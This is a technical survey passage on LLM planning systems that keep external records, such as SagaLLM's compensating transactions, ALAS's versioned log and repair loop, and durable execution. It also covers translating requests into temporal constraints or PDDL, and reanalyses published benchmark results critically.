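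The next check then starts from the system's logged commitments, regardless of what the model retains. But the log covers only the system's own actions, so it does not include James's delay until someone reports it.

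## Keeping commitments and dependencies in an outside record

A planning system must reliably store the state that its checker uses. SagaLLM uses a method from databases to undo half-finished work. ALAS adds a log with numbered versions and a procedure for repairing part of a plan.

### SagaLLM's three stores

Chang and Geng explain SagaLLM with the example of a round trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with four days in Berlin, two in Cologne and a budget of $5,000. People draw up the itinerary and the user approves it. SagaLLM then makes five bookings: the flight to Berlin (T1), the Berlin hotel (T2), the train to Cologne (T3), the Cologne hotel (T4) and the flight home (T5).

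The table shows what its three stores might hold after the first two bookings. The entry types come from Chang and Geng's design, but the details are invented.

| Store | What it holds | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application state | Dates, bookings, prices and the user's limits | Berlin, 11–15 June. Flight confirmed: $900, fee of $150 to cancel. Hotel confirmed: $600, fee of $50 to cancel. Budget left: $3,500 |
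| Operation state | What each agent did, when and why, and how to undo it | 09:14: hotel agent booked the room. Reason: three stars, near the station. To undo: cancel the reservation and record the refund |
| Dependency state | Which steps need which others, and whether the conditions hold | Hotel needs the flight to land on 11 June: true. Train must leave on the day of checkout, 15 June: not yet booked. Total at most $5,000: true |

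A single commitment, such as the hotel room, appears in all three stores. The booking agents maintain the application state, a coordinator agent maintains the operation state, and a validator agent maintains the dependency state. After a cancellation, these agents all have to make matching changes, or the stores will contradict each other.

The dependency store is a graph. Each link is a triple $(o_i, o_j, c_{ij})$, meaning that operation $o_j$ depends on operation $o_i$ under condition $c_{ij}$. In the example, $o_i$ is the flight, $o_j$ is the hotel and the condition is that the plane lands on 11 June. Conditions can be joined with "and" and "or", so the stay in Cologne could depend on a seat on either a train or a bus.

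### Sagas and compensation

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay shorter ones by holding on to data they need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the part already done.

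In SagaLLM, each step $T_i$ has a compensation $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the full sequence of actions is

$$T_1, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_1.$$

The failed step needs no compensation if it left nothing behind. The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. Exact reverse order isn't always necessary. According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, some steps can be undone in parallel. For instance, the hotel and flight cancellations could be sent at the same time.

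Suppose SagaLLM has booked the flight and the Berlin hotel, and then finds no train seats for 15 June. A plain saga would continue like this:

| Event | Bookings in force | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| T1: book the flight | Flight | $4,100 |
| T2: book the Berlin hotel | Flight, hotel | $3,500 |
| T3: the train booking fails | Flight, hotel | $3,500 |
| C2: cancel the hotel, with a $50 fee | Flight | $4,050 |
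| C1: cancel the flight, with a $150 fee | None | $4,800 |

This is a drastic response to one full train. The dependency store allows a smaller response, because SagaLLM can search the graph for the operations the failure affects. Neither the flight nor the Berlin hotel depends on the train, so both bookings can stay. If there are train seats on 16 June, the traveller needs one more night in Berlin. The Cologne hotel stay would start a day later, which costs nothing because no agent has booked it yet.

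SagaLLM's recovery procedure has five steps: detect the failure, find the affected operations, compensate them in reverse order of dependency, check that the stores are consistent, and replan the affected part. If no new plan satisfies the constraints, the problem goes back to the people who drew up the itinerary. Cancelling everything would make sense if the traveller had no way to reach Cologne and did not want to make the trip without going there.

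A problem with the flight would affect more of the plan. Chang and Geng's compensation for a flight includes rechecking the hotel and train bookings, since both depend on the arrival date.

### What compensation cannot restore

Chang and Geng require a failed sequence to end in a rollback that "returns the system to" its original state, which a saga can't guarantee. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a paper on database theory, guarantees only that compensation leads to a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the original transaction had never happened.

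In the example, the difference is $200 in cancellation fees. SagaLLM's compensations for flights and hotels include restoring the budget. The program has to add back the actual refund, because if it reset the balance to $5,000, later planning could overspend by $200 and still pass every check.

Some effects cannot be reversed. If an agent has written to a friend in Cologne to announce the visit, it can send a correction, but the friend may already have taken the day off. If the agent cancels a hotel room and later tries to book it again, the room may be gone or cost more. These problems are inherent in sagas, because a saga lets other people act on a step before the whole sequence has finished.

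The compensation can also be wrong. In classical sagas, programmers write the compensations in advance, while SagaLLM has a language model generate them and a validator check them. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of this generated code to future work. A planner can rely less on compensation by checking for train seats before it books anything and by leaving the bookings that are hardest to cancel until the end.

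### ALAS's log and restore points

ALAS writes every event to a log. Geng and Chang specify the fields of an entry: a time, the step concerned, the type of event, the details, a version number and a label that ties related entries together. If ALAS managed the Berlin trip, the entry for the extra hotel night might look like this:

```
{"ts": "2025-06-01T09:20:00Z", "nodeId": "berlin_hotel",
 "eventType": "RepairCommit", "payload": {"checkout": "2025-06-16"},
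 "version": 7, "correlationId": "trip-42"}
```

Other event types record the start and end of a step, the validator's verdicts, retries, timeouts and compensations. Each successful repair creates a new version of the plan and keeps the old one, so version 6 can still be restored. Restoring it doesn't undo actions already taken, so if the hotel has already confirmed the extra night, somebody still has to cancel it.

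The validator's short log extracts must contain every relevant rule. If it receives only the entries about the Berlin hotel, it can confirm that the dates match the train, but not that the trip is still within budget.

If the connection drops just after ALAS requests a hotel room, ALAS cannot tell whether the hotel received the request, so a retry could book the room twice. ALAS therefore gives each intended action an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries, and looks up the key before acting. If the action has already succeeded, ALAS returns the stored result, and if the action is still pending, it waits. This prevents a double booking only if the first success reached the log, or if the hotel's own system also recognises the key.

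When something goes wrong, ALAS repairs the plan in a loop:

1. Find the smallest part of the plan that the problem affects.
2. Propose minimal edits there and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Have the validator check the edited part.
4. If it passes, save a new version of the log.
5. If it fails, widen the affected part and try again, or plan everything again once the cost passes a limit.

The plan's designer also marks what a repair may change about each link between steps: its timing, its order, the resource it uses, or nothing.

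### A machine breaks down

Geng and Chang demonstrate the repair on a job-shop problem, a standard type of scheduling task. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation needs a particular machine, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The example has five jobs and three machines, M0, M1 and M2. The original schedule takes 19 time units, but M1 is then out of service from time 5 to time 8.

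In the first phase, operations only move later. M1's agent moves the third operation of job 2 to time 8 and notifies M2's agent, which delays two operations on its machine and notifies M0's agent. According to the text of the first ALAS paper, the schedule now takes 26 units.

In the second phase, the agents reorder the queues. M1's agent moves the last operations of jobs 2 and 4 to the end of its queue, where they delay no other operations in those jobs. The first operation of job 3 and the second of job 1 can then start seven units earlier. Bringing work forward carries a penalty, since parts have to reach the machine sooner, so the agents do it only when the time saved outweighs the penalty. The final schedule takes 22 units.

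The figure of 26 is almost certainly wrong. The caption of the first-phase diagrams gives 22, and the text of the later ALAS paper no longer mentions 26. The time axis of its diagrams ends at 24, so a schedule of 26 units would not fit.

Another reason to favour 22 is that, if M1 loses no finished work, the factory can do everything after time 5 three units later. The order of operations doesn't change, so the schedule stays valid and ends at 19 + 3 = 22. The text of the first paper also describes moving two operations to start at time 22. With a delay of three units, they would originally have started at 19 or later, but the original schedule ended at 19.

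Lost work could lengthen the delay, because Geng and Chang's procedure moves an interrupted operation to the end of the stoppage. But a seven-unit delay would require the third operation of job 2 to have started by time 1, leaving at most one time unit for the two operations before it.

If 22 is right for the first phase, the reordering in the second phase did not shorten the schedule, so the example is not evidence that reordering helps. It does show how a delay passes from one machine to the next.

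### When replanning gives a better schedule

A smaller case shows what local repair can miss. Job 1 needs two hours on machine A and then five on machine B. Job 2 needs four hours on A and then two on B. With job 1 first on both machines, everything is done after nine hours. Before work begins, the factory learns that the parts for job 1 will arrive four hours late. There are four possible orders:

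| Order on A | Order on B | Everything done after |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1, job 2 | Job 1, job 2 | 13 hours |
| Job 2, job 1 | Job 1, job 2 | 13 hours |
| Job 1, job 2 | Job 2, job 1 | 17 hours |
| Job 2, job 1 | Job 2, job 1 | 11 hours |

Keeping the old order takes 13 hours. Swapping the jobs on only one machine leaves the schedule the same length or makes it longer, but swapping them on both cuts it to 11 hours. ALAS's repair procedure tries one swap at a time and keeps it only if the schedule gets shorter, so it would stay at 13 hours. A planner that started from scratch would find the 11-hour schedule, which is the shortest possible because job 1 needs seven hours after its parts arrive.

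Local repair therefore does worse when an improvement takes several changes at once. Geng and Chang concede that replanning everything is "theoretically optimal", but argue that it disrupts too much work already under way. For example, if workers have already set up machine A for job 1 and a changeover takes three hours, keeping the old order is better. But a full replanner can also include changeover time in its calculation, so this is a reason to account for disruption rather than to search only plans close to the current one.

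The other advantage of local repair is speed, but it is fast only because it accepts less than the best answer. Geng and Chang prove that deciding whether a limited number of edits can bring a schedule under a target length is strongly NP-hard. In the worst case, finding the best repair is as hard as finding the best schedule from scratch.

### A repair that ran out of rounds

The later ALAS paper prints a log of one repair on a benchmark problem with 20 jobs of 15 operations each. The first schedule had 88 violations. Over five rounds, the number fell to 76, 28, 10, 6 and 2. ALAS then reached its round limit, fell back on replanning everything and halted with a warning that a person might have to step in.

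More rounds would not have helped, because the remaining errors included three jobs missing from the schedule, and the repair procedure can delay, swap and re-time operations but cannot add them. The printed procedure also goes through every job and every machine in each round, so the repair was not local.

The log also shows gaps in the checker. The schedule contained 244 of the 300 operations. The three missing jobs account for 45 of the 56 absent operations, and the final list of errors omits the other 11, which belong to other jobs. As printed, the checker tests only whether each job appears somewhere in the schedule.

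The checker also never compares an operation's scheduled length with the length the job requires. The last stage of the repair sets the length to one time unit for any operation that doesn't end after it starts, so an operation that needs 39 units could shrink to one and still pass. The checker as printed is not sound, but comparing each schedule with the original list of operations would fix both problems.

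### Atomic Task Graph

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Task Graph*, use a dependency graph to control how an agent calls its tools. Each node is one tool call, and each link means that the output of one call is part of the input of another. Calls that do not depend on each other can run at the same time.

The system starts with a coarse task and splits it until every part is a single tool call. For example, if the task is to check tomorrow's weather in Beijing and give travel advice, the system first divides it into fetching the weather, working out what the traveller needs and writing the advice. It then splits those parts further, such as into separate decisions about an umbrella and clothing. Each group of smaller steps must take the same inputs and give the same kind of output as the step it replaces, so the rest of the graph does not have to change.

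The system keeps every intermediate version of the graph and uses this history to decide how much to repair. If the umbrella and clothing decisions both fail, it finds the smallest earlier step that both came from, in this case working out what the traveller needs. It repairs the part of the graph that came from that step, along with any later steps that use its output, and leaves the weather data unchanged.

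A repair has to cover those later steps even when they look fine. *EviGraph* (2026), a system for research agents, requires this explicitly. If an experiment changes, the system must regenerate every finding and claim that depends on it, even where the old text still seems plausible, and must leave unrelated work untouched.

Zhang and colleagues tested Atomic Task Graph with three small open models. Llama 3 8B completed 64% of simulated household tasks with Atomic Task Graph, 21% with another graph-based method, and 3% with the step-by-step method ReAct. GPT-4 with ReAct completed 41%. Besides using a graph, the system rehearses the plan before acting, and scores fell when the researchers removed either the rehearsal or the repair. Current models are far stronger than the ones in this test and may gain much less.

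The design also does not handle commitments in SagaLLM's sense. A repair can replace a tool, add a missing step or change a link, but none of these would cancel a train ticket already bought under an earlier version of the plan.

### Durable execution in ordinary software

Much of this machinery is not specific to language models. ALAS translates its plans into the formats of two existing workflow systems, Amazon States Language and Argo Workflows, which already handle retries and timeouts. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a related pattern that developers now use for agents that work for days or weeks.

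In durable execution, the system that runs the program records the result of every step that interacts with anything outside the program. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, but skips each completed step and uses the recorded result. By the time it reaches the point where it stopped, it has rebuilt its state.

Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the server restarts after the approval, the program runs again and reads the quotes and the approval from the record, so the manager does not get a second request. It then places the order. The record should also include the language model's answers, because if the model is called again, it might choose a different supplier from the one the manager approved.

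Durable execution and ALAS's log both protect against losing the record of what the program has done. They differ in how they handle a plan that no longer works. Replaying the record returns the program to the same point with the same plan, so the agent still has to decide what to do if the supplier raises the price. ALAS's repair loop is meant to handle that decision.

### How a record can fail

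An event may happen without being recorded. SagaLLM checks a booking's inputs, makes the booking, checks the result, enters it in the record and then stores the instructions for undoing it. If the program crashes just after the hotel accepts the booking, the reservation will be missing from the record, and a restarted program may book a second room.

Writing the entry before acting, as *Mnemosyne* does, creates the opposite risk that, after a crash, the record may contain a booking the hotel never received. Neither order is safe unless the program asks the hotel what bookings it has before continuing. This works only if the hotel can answer, and a sent message or a bank transfer may be harder to confirm.

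The world can also change without the program being notified, as when James's flight is delayed. Prakash lists this among the problems durable execution does not solve, along with outcomes the agent never sees. If the railway cancels the train to Cologne and its email goes to an address nobody reads, the record will still show a confirmed seat. Storing the time of the last confirmation with each entry would at least show which confirmations are old, and an agent could recheck those entries before making a payment or other commitment that depends on them.

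The dependency graph can be incomplete in the same way. In SagaLLM, a language model works out the dependencies. If it misses the link between the flight and the hotel, the hotel booking will stay in place when the flight is cancelled.

Finally, a model can produce a plan that contradicts a correct record. Chang and Geng's wedding problem includes a clear case from before the traffic accident. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 wrote a schedule that listed the tailor's closing time as 14:00, then on the next line had Pat collecting the clothes there from 14:10. Storing the closing time a second time would probably have changed little.

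Chang and Geng suggest checking the plan at 12:50, when Pat leaves the airport, and at 13:30, when Chris becomes free. Either check would have been early enough, since Pat could have driven straight to the tailor and arrived at 13:20, and Chris could have been there by 13:45. But a check helps only if the program compares the two times itself and holds back Pat's route until the plan passes.

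## Translating a request into dependencies and time limits

A program can compare a tailor's closing time with a pickup time only if both are in a form it can calculate with. In most of the systems that keep an external record, a language model writes the entries from the user's request. If the model gets an entry wrong, every later check that uses that entry relies on the mistake.

### Deadlines as inequalities

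Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, described a simple form for entries about time, the simple temporal network. Each event, such as a landing, is a variable whose value is the time it happens. Each limit sets a minimum and a maximum for the time between two events:

$$a_{ij} \le X_j - X_i \le b_{ij}.$$

A fixed starting point, $X_0 = 0$, makes it possible to express clock times as well. In the disrupted version of the family dinner, James lands at 16:00 (960 minutes after midnight) and has to be home by 18:00 (1080 minutes). Let $L$ be the time James lands and $H$ the time he gets home, leaving out luggage and car rental for now.

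| Requirement | Inequality | Rewritten as an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| James lands no earlier than 960 | $L \ge 960$ | $0 - L \le -960$ |
| The drive takes at least 60 minutes | $H - L \ge 60$ | $L - H \le -60$ |
| He is home by 1080 | $H \le 1080$ | $H - 0 \le 1080$ |

Adding up the last column cancels both variables and leaves $0 \le 1080 - 60 - 960 = 60$, which is true with 60 minutes to spare. If James landed at 17:10 (1030), the sum would be $0 \le 1080 - 60 - 1030 = -10$. That is false, so no schedule could get him home in time.

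A program can find such contradictions by treating the network as a graph. For each inequality $X_j - X_i \le w$, it draws an arrow from $i$ to $j$ with weight $w$. The three arrows form a loop with a total weight of 60 in the first case and −10 in the second. A schedule exists if and only if no loop has a negative total. A negative loop always produces a contradiction like the one above. If there is no negative loop, every event has a shortest distance from the starting point, and using those distances as event times satisfies every limit.

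That schedule puts each event as late as possible, and the distances back to the starting point give the earliest times. James can get home at any time from 17:00 to 18:00. The number of basic steps grows with the cube of the number of events, so 20 events take only about 8,000. When a flight time changes, the program replaces one number and recalculates. If no schedule exists, the negative loop shows which requirements conflict.

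### Choosing a driver

Every limit in a simple temporal network always applies, so the network cannot represent a choice between James and Michael fetching Emily, where each option brings different limits. The table shows the four ways to divide the two pickups. Michael is at the house and Emily is ready at the airport from 15:00, and Sarah stays with the oven. The last column allows James 30 minutes for luggage and 30 minutes for renting the car.

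| Fetches Emily | Fetches Grandma | Michael home | James home, no luggage or rental time | James home, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | Michael | 17:30 | 17:00 | 18:00 |
| James | Michael | 16:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 |
| Michael | James | 17:00 | 17:30 | 18:30 |
| James | James | 15:00 | 17:30 | 18:30 |

Each row is a separate simple network. With luggage and rental time included, only the first two work, and in the second Emily has to wait two hours for James. A program can easily test four networks, but three drivers and ten passengers would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ networks.

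Dechter and colleagues also describe a more general network, in which the time between two events can fall into any of several ranges. Their example is a commuter who takes 30 to 40 minutes by car or at least 60 by bus. Deciding whether such a network has a valid schedule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even this network doesn't directly represent a choice of driver, because that choice changes which events the limits connect.

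A constraint solver such as Google's CP-SAT can handle the choice of which driver fetches each passenger. It allows a yes-or-no variable for each pair of driver and passenger, a rule that exactly one driver fetches each passenger, and time limits that apply only when the matching variable is "yes". The rule about the oven also involves a choice, since any family member can stay with it. A budget also needs a more general solver, because it isn't a difference between two times.

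### Files that do not parse or have no solution

Some translation errors are easy to notice because the solver cannot read the file or finds no plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* measures both on the NL-PDDL-Bench benchmark. The domain file already exists, and the model writes only the task file. The researchers tested four small models on 1,000 tasks, before and after training them on correct examples and letting them revise files using error messages from the planner.

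| Model | Files that parse | Parsed files with a plan | Files that parse, after | Parsed files with a plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.1% | 24.8% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84.6% | 32.4% | 90.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 37.5% | 79.0% | 37.6% |

The second percentage covers only the files that parsed. Of all Llama's files, about 7% led to a plan before training and 69% afterwards. Training produced nearly all of this improvement, and the error messages added little. GPT-OSS got worse with training, and the error messages only brought it back to about where it started.

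In a typical failure, a logistics file lists the package, the truck and both places but leaves out the road between them. The planner finds no plan, and its report helps the model add the road. If the model instead invents a road, the mistake is harder to notice because the planner will return a plan that uses it.

Every task in the test has a solution, so feedback that pushes the model towards a solvable file usually also pushes it towards a correct one. If a user asked for something impossible, the same feedback could lead the model to invent a road or drop a real constraint.

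### Files that lead to the wrong plan

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, set models a harder task. From a short description that leaves out preconditions and effects, the model has to write both the domain file and the task file. It can edit the files, check their syntax, run a planner and ask a second language model to review the plan. The researchers then ran the final plan in a simulator with the correct rules. These are the results for 106 tasks:

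| Model | Does not parse | No plan found | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Across the six models, the planner found a plan in 364 cases, and 136 of those plans failed in the simulator. Converting the plans to the simulator's format may have caused a few of these failures, since about 2% of correct plans failed after conversion.

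In one group of tasks, a robot arm must sort coloured rings onto pegs. The task description omits the rule that a ring underneath another cannot be moved. The models often omitted this rule from their PDDL files too, and the planner then took rings from the bottom of a stack. The reviewing model receives the request and the plan but not the PDDL, and it can detect that such a move is physically impossible. Without the reviewer, DeepSeek's score on these tasks fell from 28 out of 30 to 12, and its total from 95 to 73.

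### Losing dependencies between steps

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on 600 tasks with durations and actions that can overlap. Each task has between 5 and 100 actions, some of which must wait for others to finish. These tasks fit the simple temporal network exactly.

Four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, either wrote the schedule directly or translated the task into PDDL2.1 or a list of actions, durations and ordering rules for CP-SAT. PDDL2.1 extends PDDL to actions with durations. The table shows average percentages.

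| What was correct | Direct schedule | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 61 | 99 | 100 |
| Durations | 61 | 24 | 100 |
| Dependencies kept | 61 | 10 | 99 |
| Goals kept | 61 | 1 | 100 |
| Total length of the schedule | 41 | 45 | 98 |
| The whole plan | 39 | 5 | 94 |

The PDDL2.1 files nearly always had the right number of actions but were missing most of the dependencies. The planner often returned a plan anyway. The plan's total duration was correct far more often than the plan itself, so a user who checked only the finishing time would miss most of the errors.

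The difference comes largely from how each notation expresses a dependency. The CP-SAT list needs only one entry to require that chopping finishes before frying starts, whereas a PDDL2.1 file needs a fact such as "chopped", an effect that makes it true and a precondition that requires it. If the model omits the precondition, the file still parses, and the planner may schedule frying before chopping is done.

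In another experiment, the models wrote a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, and a program converted it to PDDL2.1. This gave correct plans for 79% of tasks, compared with 0.1% when the models wrote the PDDL2.1 themselves. The models could evidently extract the needed information from most requests but failed to express it correctly in PDDL2.1.

Rewriting the whole description after every change gives a model new chances to lose part of it. On kitchen tasks that changed partway through, the CP-SAT approach produced correct plans in 46% of cases when the models rewrote everything. That rose to 85% when they updated only the affected entries and the program kept the actions already completed or under way.

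### Facts the user never mentioned

Even an accurate translation of a request can miss dependencies or time limits, because people leave out what seems obvious. In the dinner problem, the original request omits luggage and the time it takes to rent a car. The models that Chang and Geng tested overlooked luggage at first.

With both delays included, the loop for James becomes $1080 - 60 - 30 - 30 - 960 = 0$, so the hour of slack disappears. If the delays were left out, a checker would approve the plans in which James fetches Grandma, and he would get home at 18:30 instead of 17:30.

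Adding every plausible fact doesn't solve the problem either. When Chang had Claude list the implicit constraints on the dinner, it included holiday traffic, winter weather and driver fatigue. The half hour o1 added for traffic would bring the loop's total to −30.

Some additions are not common sense. The revised problem in the first ALAS paper by Geng and Chang states that Grandma prefers Michael to fetch her and that she and Sarah would rather not cook together, but nothing in the original request suggests either preference. Chang and Geng would rather have a person supervise what a model adds.

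Uncertain facts cause a related problem, because ordinary PDDL has no way to mark a fact as probable. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models search for a coin in a building whose layout they did not know. Some prompts gave statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Models that were allowed to assume missing facts often wrote the more likely connections into their PDDL files as certain facts.

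A fact can also become outdated. In the same study, DeepSeek-Flash wrote the state in a formal language but often left the agent's old location in the file after the agent had moved. The planner then worked out a route from the wrong room.

### Why a sound checker can approve the wrong plan

A sound checker guarantees only that a plan meets the constraints in its file. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives a precise account of what can go wrong. Applied to planning, let $F$ be the set of plans that the formal description allows and $U$ the set that the user would accept. A correct description has $F = U$, and there are two ways to miss it:

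- If $F$ contains plans outside $U$, the description is too loose. Leaving out the luggage time has this effect.
- If $U$ contains plans outside $F$, the description is too strict. The extra half hour of traffic would rule out plans that the family would accept.

No program can compare the two sets automatically, because only the user knows what belongs in $U$.

Both errors occur in formal descriptions of what software should do. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that ruled out only pairs of even numbers, so the condition accepted 3 and 6. A verifier using it could certify a faulty program. On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a condition that rejected correct answers.

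Reference descriptions can be wrong too. An audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged possible errors in 80 of the 161 descriptions that one benchmark used as its standard of correctness.

A parser can catch a description it can't read, and a solver can catch one that has no solution, but usually neither catches a description that is too loose. Testing the description on example plans can reveal more errors. Before relying on the dinner file, a program could show the family a schedule in which James lands at 16:00 and drives off immediately. If the family rejects it but the checker accepts it, the file is missing a constraint. If the family accepts a schedule that the checker rejects, a constraint is too strict.

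A program can also read the entries back to the user: "James lands at 16:00. The drive takes 60 minutes. He must be home by 18:00." It should build these sentences from the stored entries, not from a model's summary of the request, because the summary may include something the record lacks. The user may still overlook a missing fact, so asking what James has to do between landing and driving is probably more useful than asking whether the list looks right.

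### Formal descriptions or plain language

A plan written in plain language avoids the errors that come from translating a request into a formal one. It can also allow for things that are hard to formalise, such as the chance that a guest might be tired after flying across the country. Aghzal and colleagues argued in 2025 for using language models mainly as translators and sources of common sense, with conventional planners doing the search. That advice made sense when models were poor at planning, but the case for it is less clear with newer models.

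In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) compared the two approaches on 300 scheduling problems. Each model wrote either a schedule or code for CP-SAT. The table shows how often the schedule met every constraint of the original problem.

| Model | Direct schedule | Code for CP-SAT |
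|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% |

A solver helped Claude greatly but did not help the other three models meet the constraints more often. Only 5% of GPT-5.5's programs failed to run, so most of its other failures were programs that ran but found no schedule or returned one that broke the original constraints.

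The solver did improve the quality of GPT-5.5's schedules. When the model wrote schedules directly, half of the valid ones were at least 37% longer than the best known. With CP-SAT, the median valid schedule matched the best known length. The gap is large, although the two medians may cover different problems. A schedule that takes a third longer may be good enough for a family dinner, but the extra time would matter a great deal to a factory.

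The notation also affects the results here. Sharma and Sharma designed a small language with seven kinds of statement, such as "this task comes before that one", and a program that turns them into CP-SAT code. Using this language, Qwen3.5 27B met every constraint in 55.3% of the problems, about as often as the much stronger models in the table. However, the language can express only the kinds of constraint its designers included.

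Plain-language planning also depends on how the user phrases the request. Sharma and Sharma (2026) found in a companion benchmark, *SCHEDBench*, that models met the constraints less often when the same problems were reworded, and that reordering the constraints had the clearest effect. A solver gives equally valid answers whatever the order of its constraints, but the model's translation of the request may still depend on the wording.

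Neither comparison includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may plan and translate better. A planner also doesn't have to formalise everything. A model could plan the dinner in ordinary language while a program stores only the landing time, driving times and deadline as a simple temporal network. That would be enough to catch the problem of James arriving at 18:30, if somebody had mentioned the luggage and the rental car.

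## Tests of what external state adds

A fair test of an external record compares the same model with and without the record, on the same tasks and with the same time and token limits. Most published tests instead compare a model alone with a system that has a record, a checker, a repair procedure and extra attempts.

A record and a checker may work only together, so separating their effects takes tests of all four combinations. The letters stand for success rates:

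| | Without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Without a record | $A$ | $C$ |
| With a record | $B$ | $D$ |

The difference $B - A$ is what the record adds to a bare model, and $D - C$ is what it adds to a system that already has a checker. The difference $D - A$ measures the combined effect of the record and the checker.

The budget matters because extra attempts can raise scores on their own, as they did for GPT-4 in Blocksworld.

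### The job-shop results of ALAS

Geng and Chang's main result for ALAS is a success rate of 83.7% on job-shop scheduling problems from five standard collections (DMU, TA, ABZ, SWV and YN). They ran ALAS with four models and also ran each model alone.

The table of success rates gives only percentages, but we can work out from them how many problems each collection contributed. For example, every DMU score is a multiple of one sixteenth, and every TA score is a multiple of one seventh. Counts of 16, 7, 3, 15 and 4 reproduce all the scores for individual collections and every overall score except the 83.7%.

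Geng and Chang calculated that figure differently, by taking ALAS's percentage with its best model for each collection and averaging the five. The table below does the same for the models on their own.

| Collection | Problems | ALAS with its best model | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMU | 16 | 15 (Claude) | 11 (GPT-4o) |
| TA | 7 | 5 (GPT-4o) | 6 (GPT-4o) |
| ABZ | 3 | 3 (DeepSeek) | 3 (DeepSeek) |
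| SWV | 15 | 8 (GPT-4o) | 8 (GPT-4o) |
| YN | 4 | 4 (GPT-4o) | 4 (GPT-4o) |
| All problems | 45 | 35 (77.8%) | 32 (71.1%) |
| Average of the five percentages | | 83.7% | 81.6% |

The average gives three ABZ problems as much weight as sixteen DMU problems. If every problem counts equally, ALAS succeeded on 35 of 45, or 77.8%. Its lead over the best single models is small either way, at three problems by the equal count and about two percentage points by the average. Both columns also make the systems look better than they would in use, because a user would have to choose a model before seeing the results.

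Holding the model fixed is closer to a fair test:

| Model | Alone | In ALAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 (68.9%) | 30 (66.7%) |
| Claude | 2 (4.4%) | 22 (48.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 (13.3%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 (6.7%) | 3 (6.7%) |

ALAS made a large difference to Claude and almost none to the other three models, even though Geng and Chang report the best version of the workflow for each model, which favours ALAS.

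Even the result for Claude is hard to interpret. "Success" here means that a run returned a result other than "N/A", so some of the improvement may come from getting usable output, not better schedules. The prompt was also unusual because it asked the model to recommend conventional scheduling algorithms, compare them and report the best finishing time. When run alone, Claude succeeded twice and GPT-4o 31 times, but this gap may reflect how each model handled that request more than its ability to plan. The paper's table lists the Claude model that ran alone as Claude Sonnet 4, while its text names the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the text is right, the comparison changed the model as well as the system.

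Geng and Chang report statistically significant gains for ALAS over GPT-4o on DMU, TA and ABZ. But on TA, ALAS succeeded on one problem fewer than GPT-4o alone. On ABZ, ALAS succeeded on all three problems and GPT-4o on two. A paired t-test on those three outcomes gives a p-value of about 0.42, far from significant, while Geng and Chang report 0.007. Their tests must use some other measure, or perhaps repeated runs.

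The efficiency claim has a similar weakness. The abstract says that ALAS cuts token use by 60%, but the appendix reports cuts of 60.9% in cost and 52.3% in tokens, compared with the average of four other multi-agent systems, each run on two models. The token saving depends on including one of those systems, AutoGen, which used about 41,000 tokens per problem with GPT-4o and 77,000 with Claude, and had no successes. The other three systems averaged about 4,100 tokens, roughly half of what ALAS used. The tables of time and tokens leave out the single models, so they don't show whether ALAS used more of either than those models did.

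### Removing parts of ALAS

Geng and Chang also ran ALAS without its repair procedure and without its validator. They measured an "optimal rate", in percent:

| Model | Full system | Without repair | Without the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 45.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude | 85.5 | 63.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 86.1 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 98.2 | 90.6 | 83.8 |

The validator and repair both seem to matter, and the validator matters more. Repair begins only after the validator rejects a schedule, so removing the validator may also disable repair, which would explain the larger drop.

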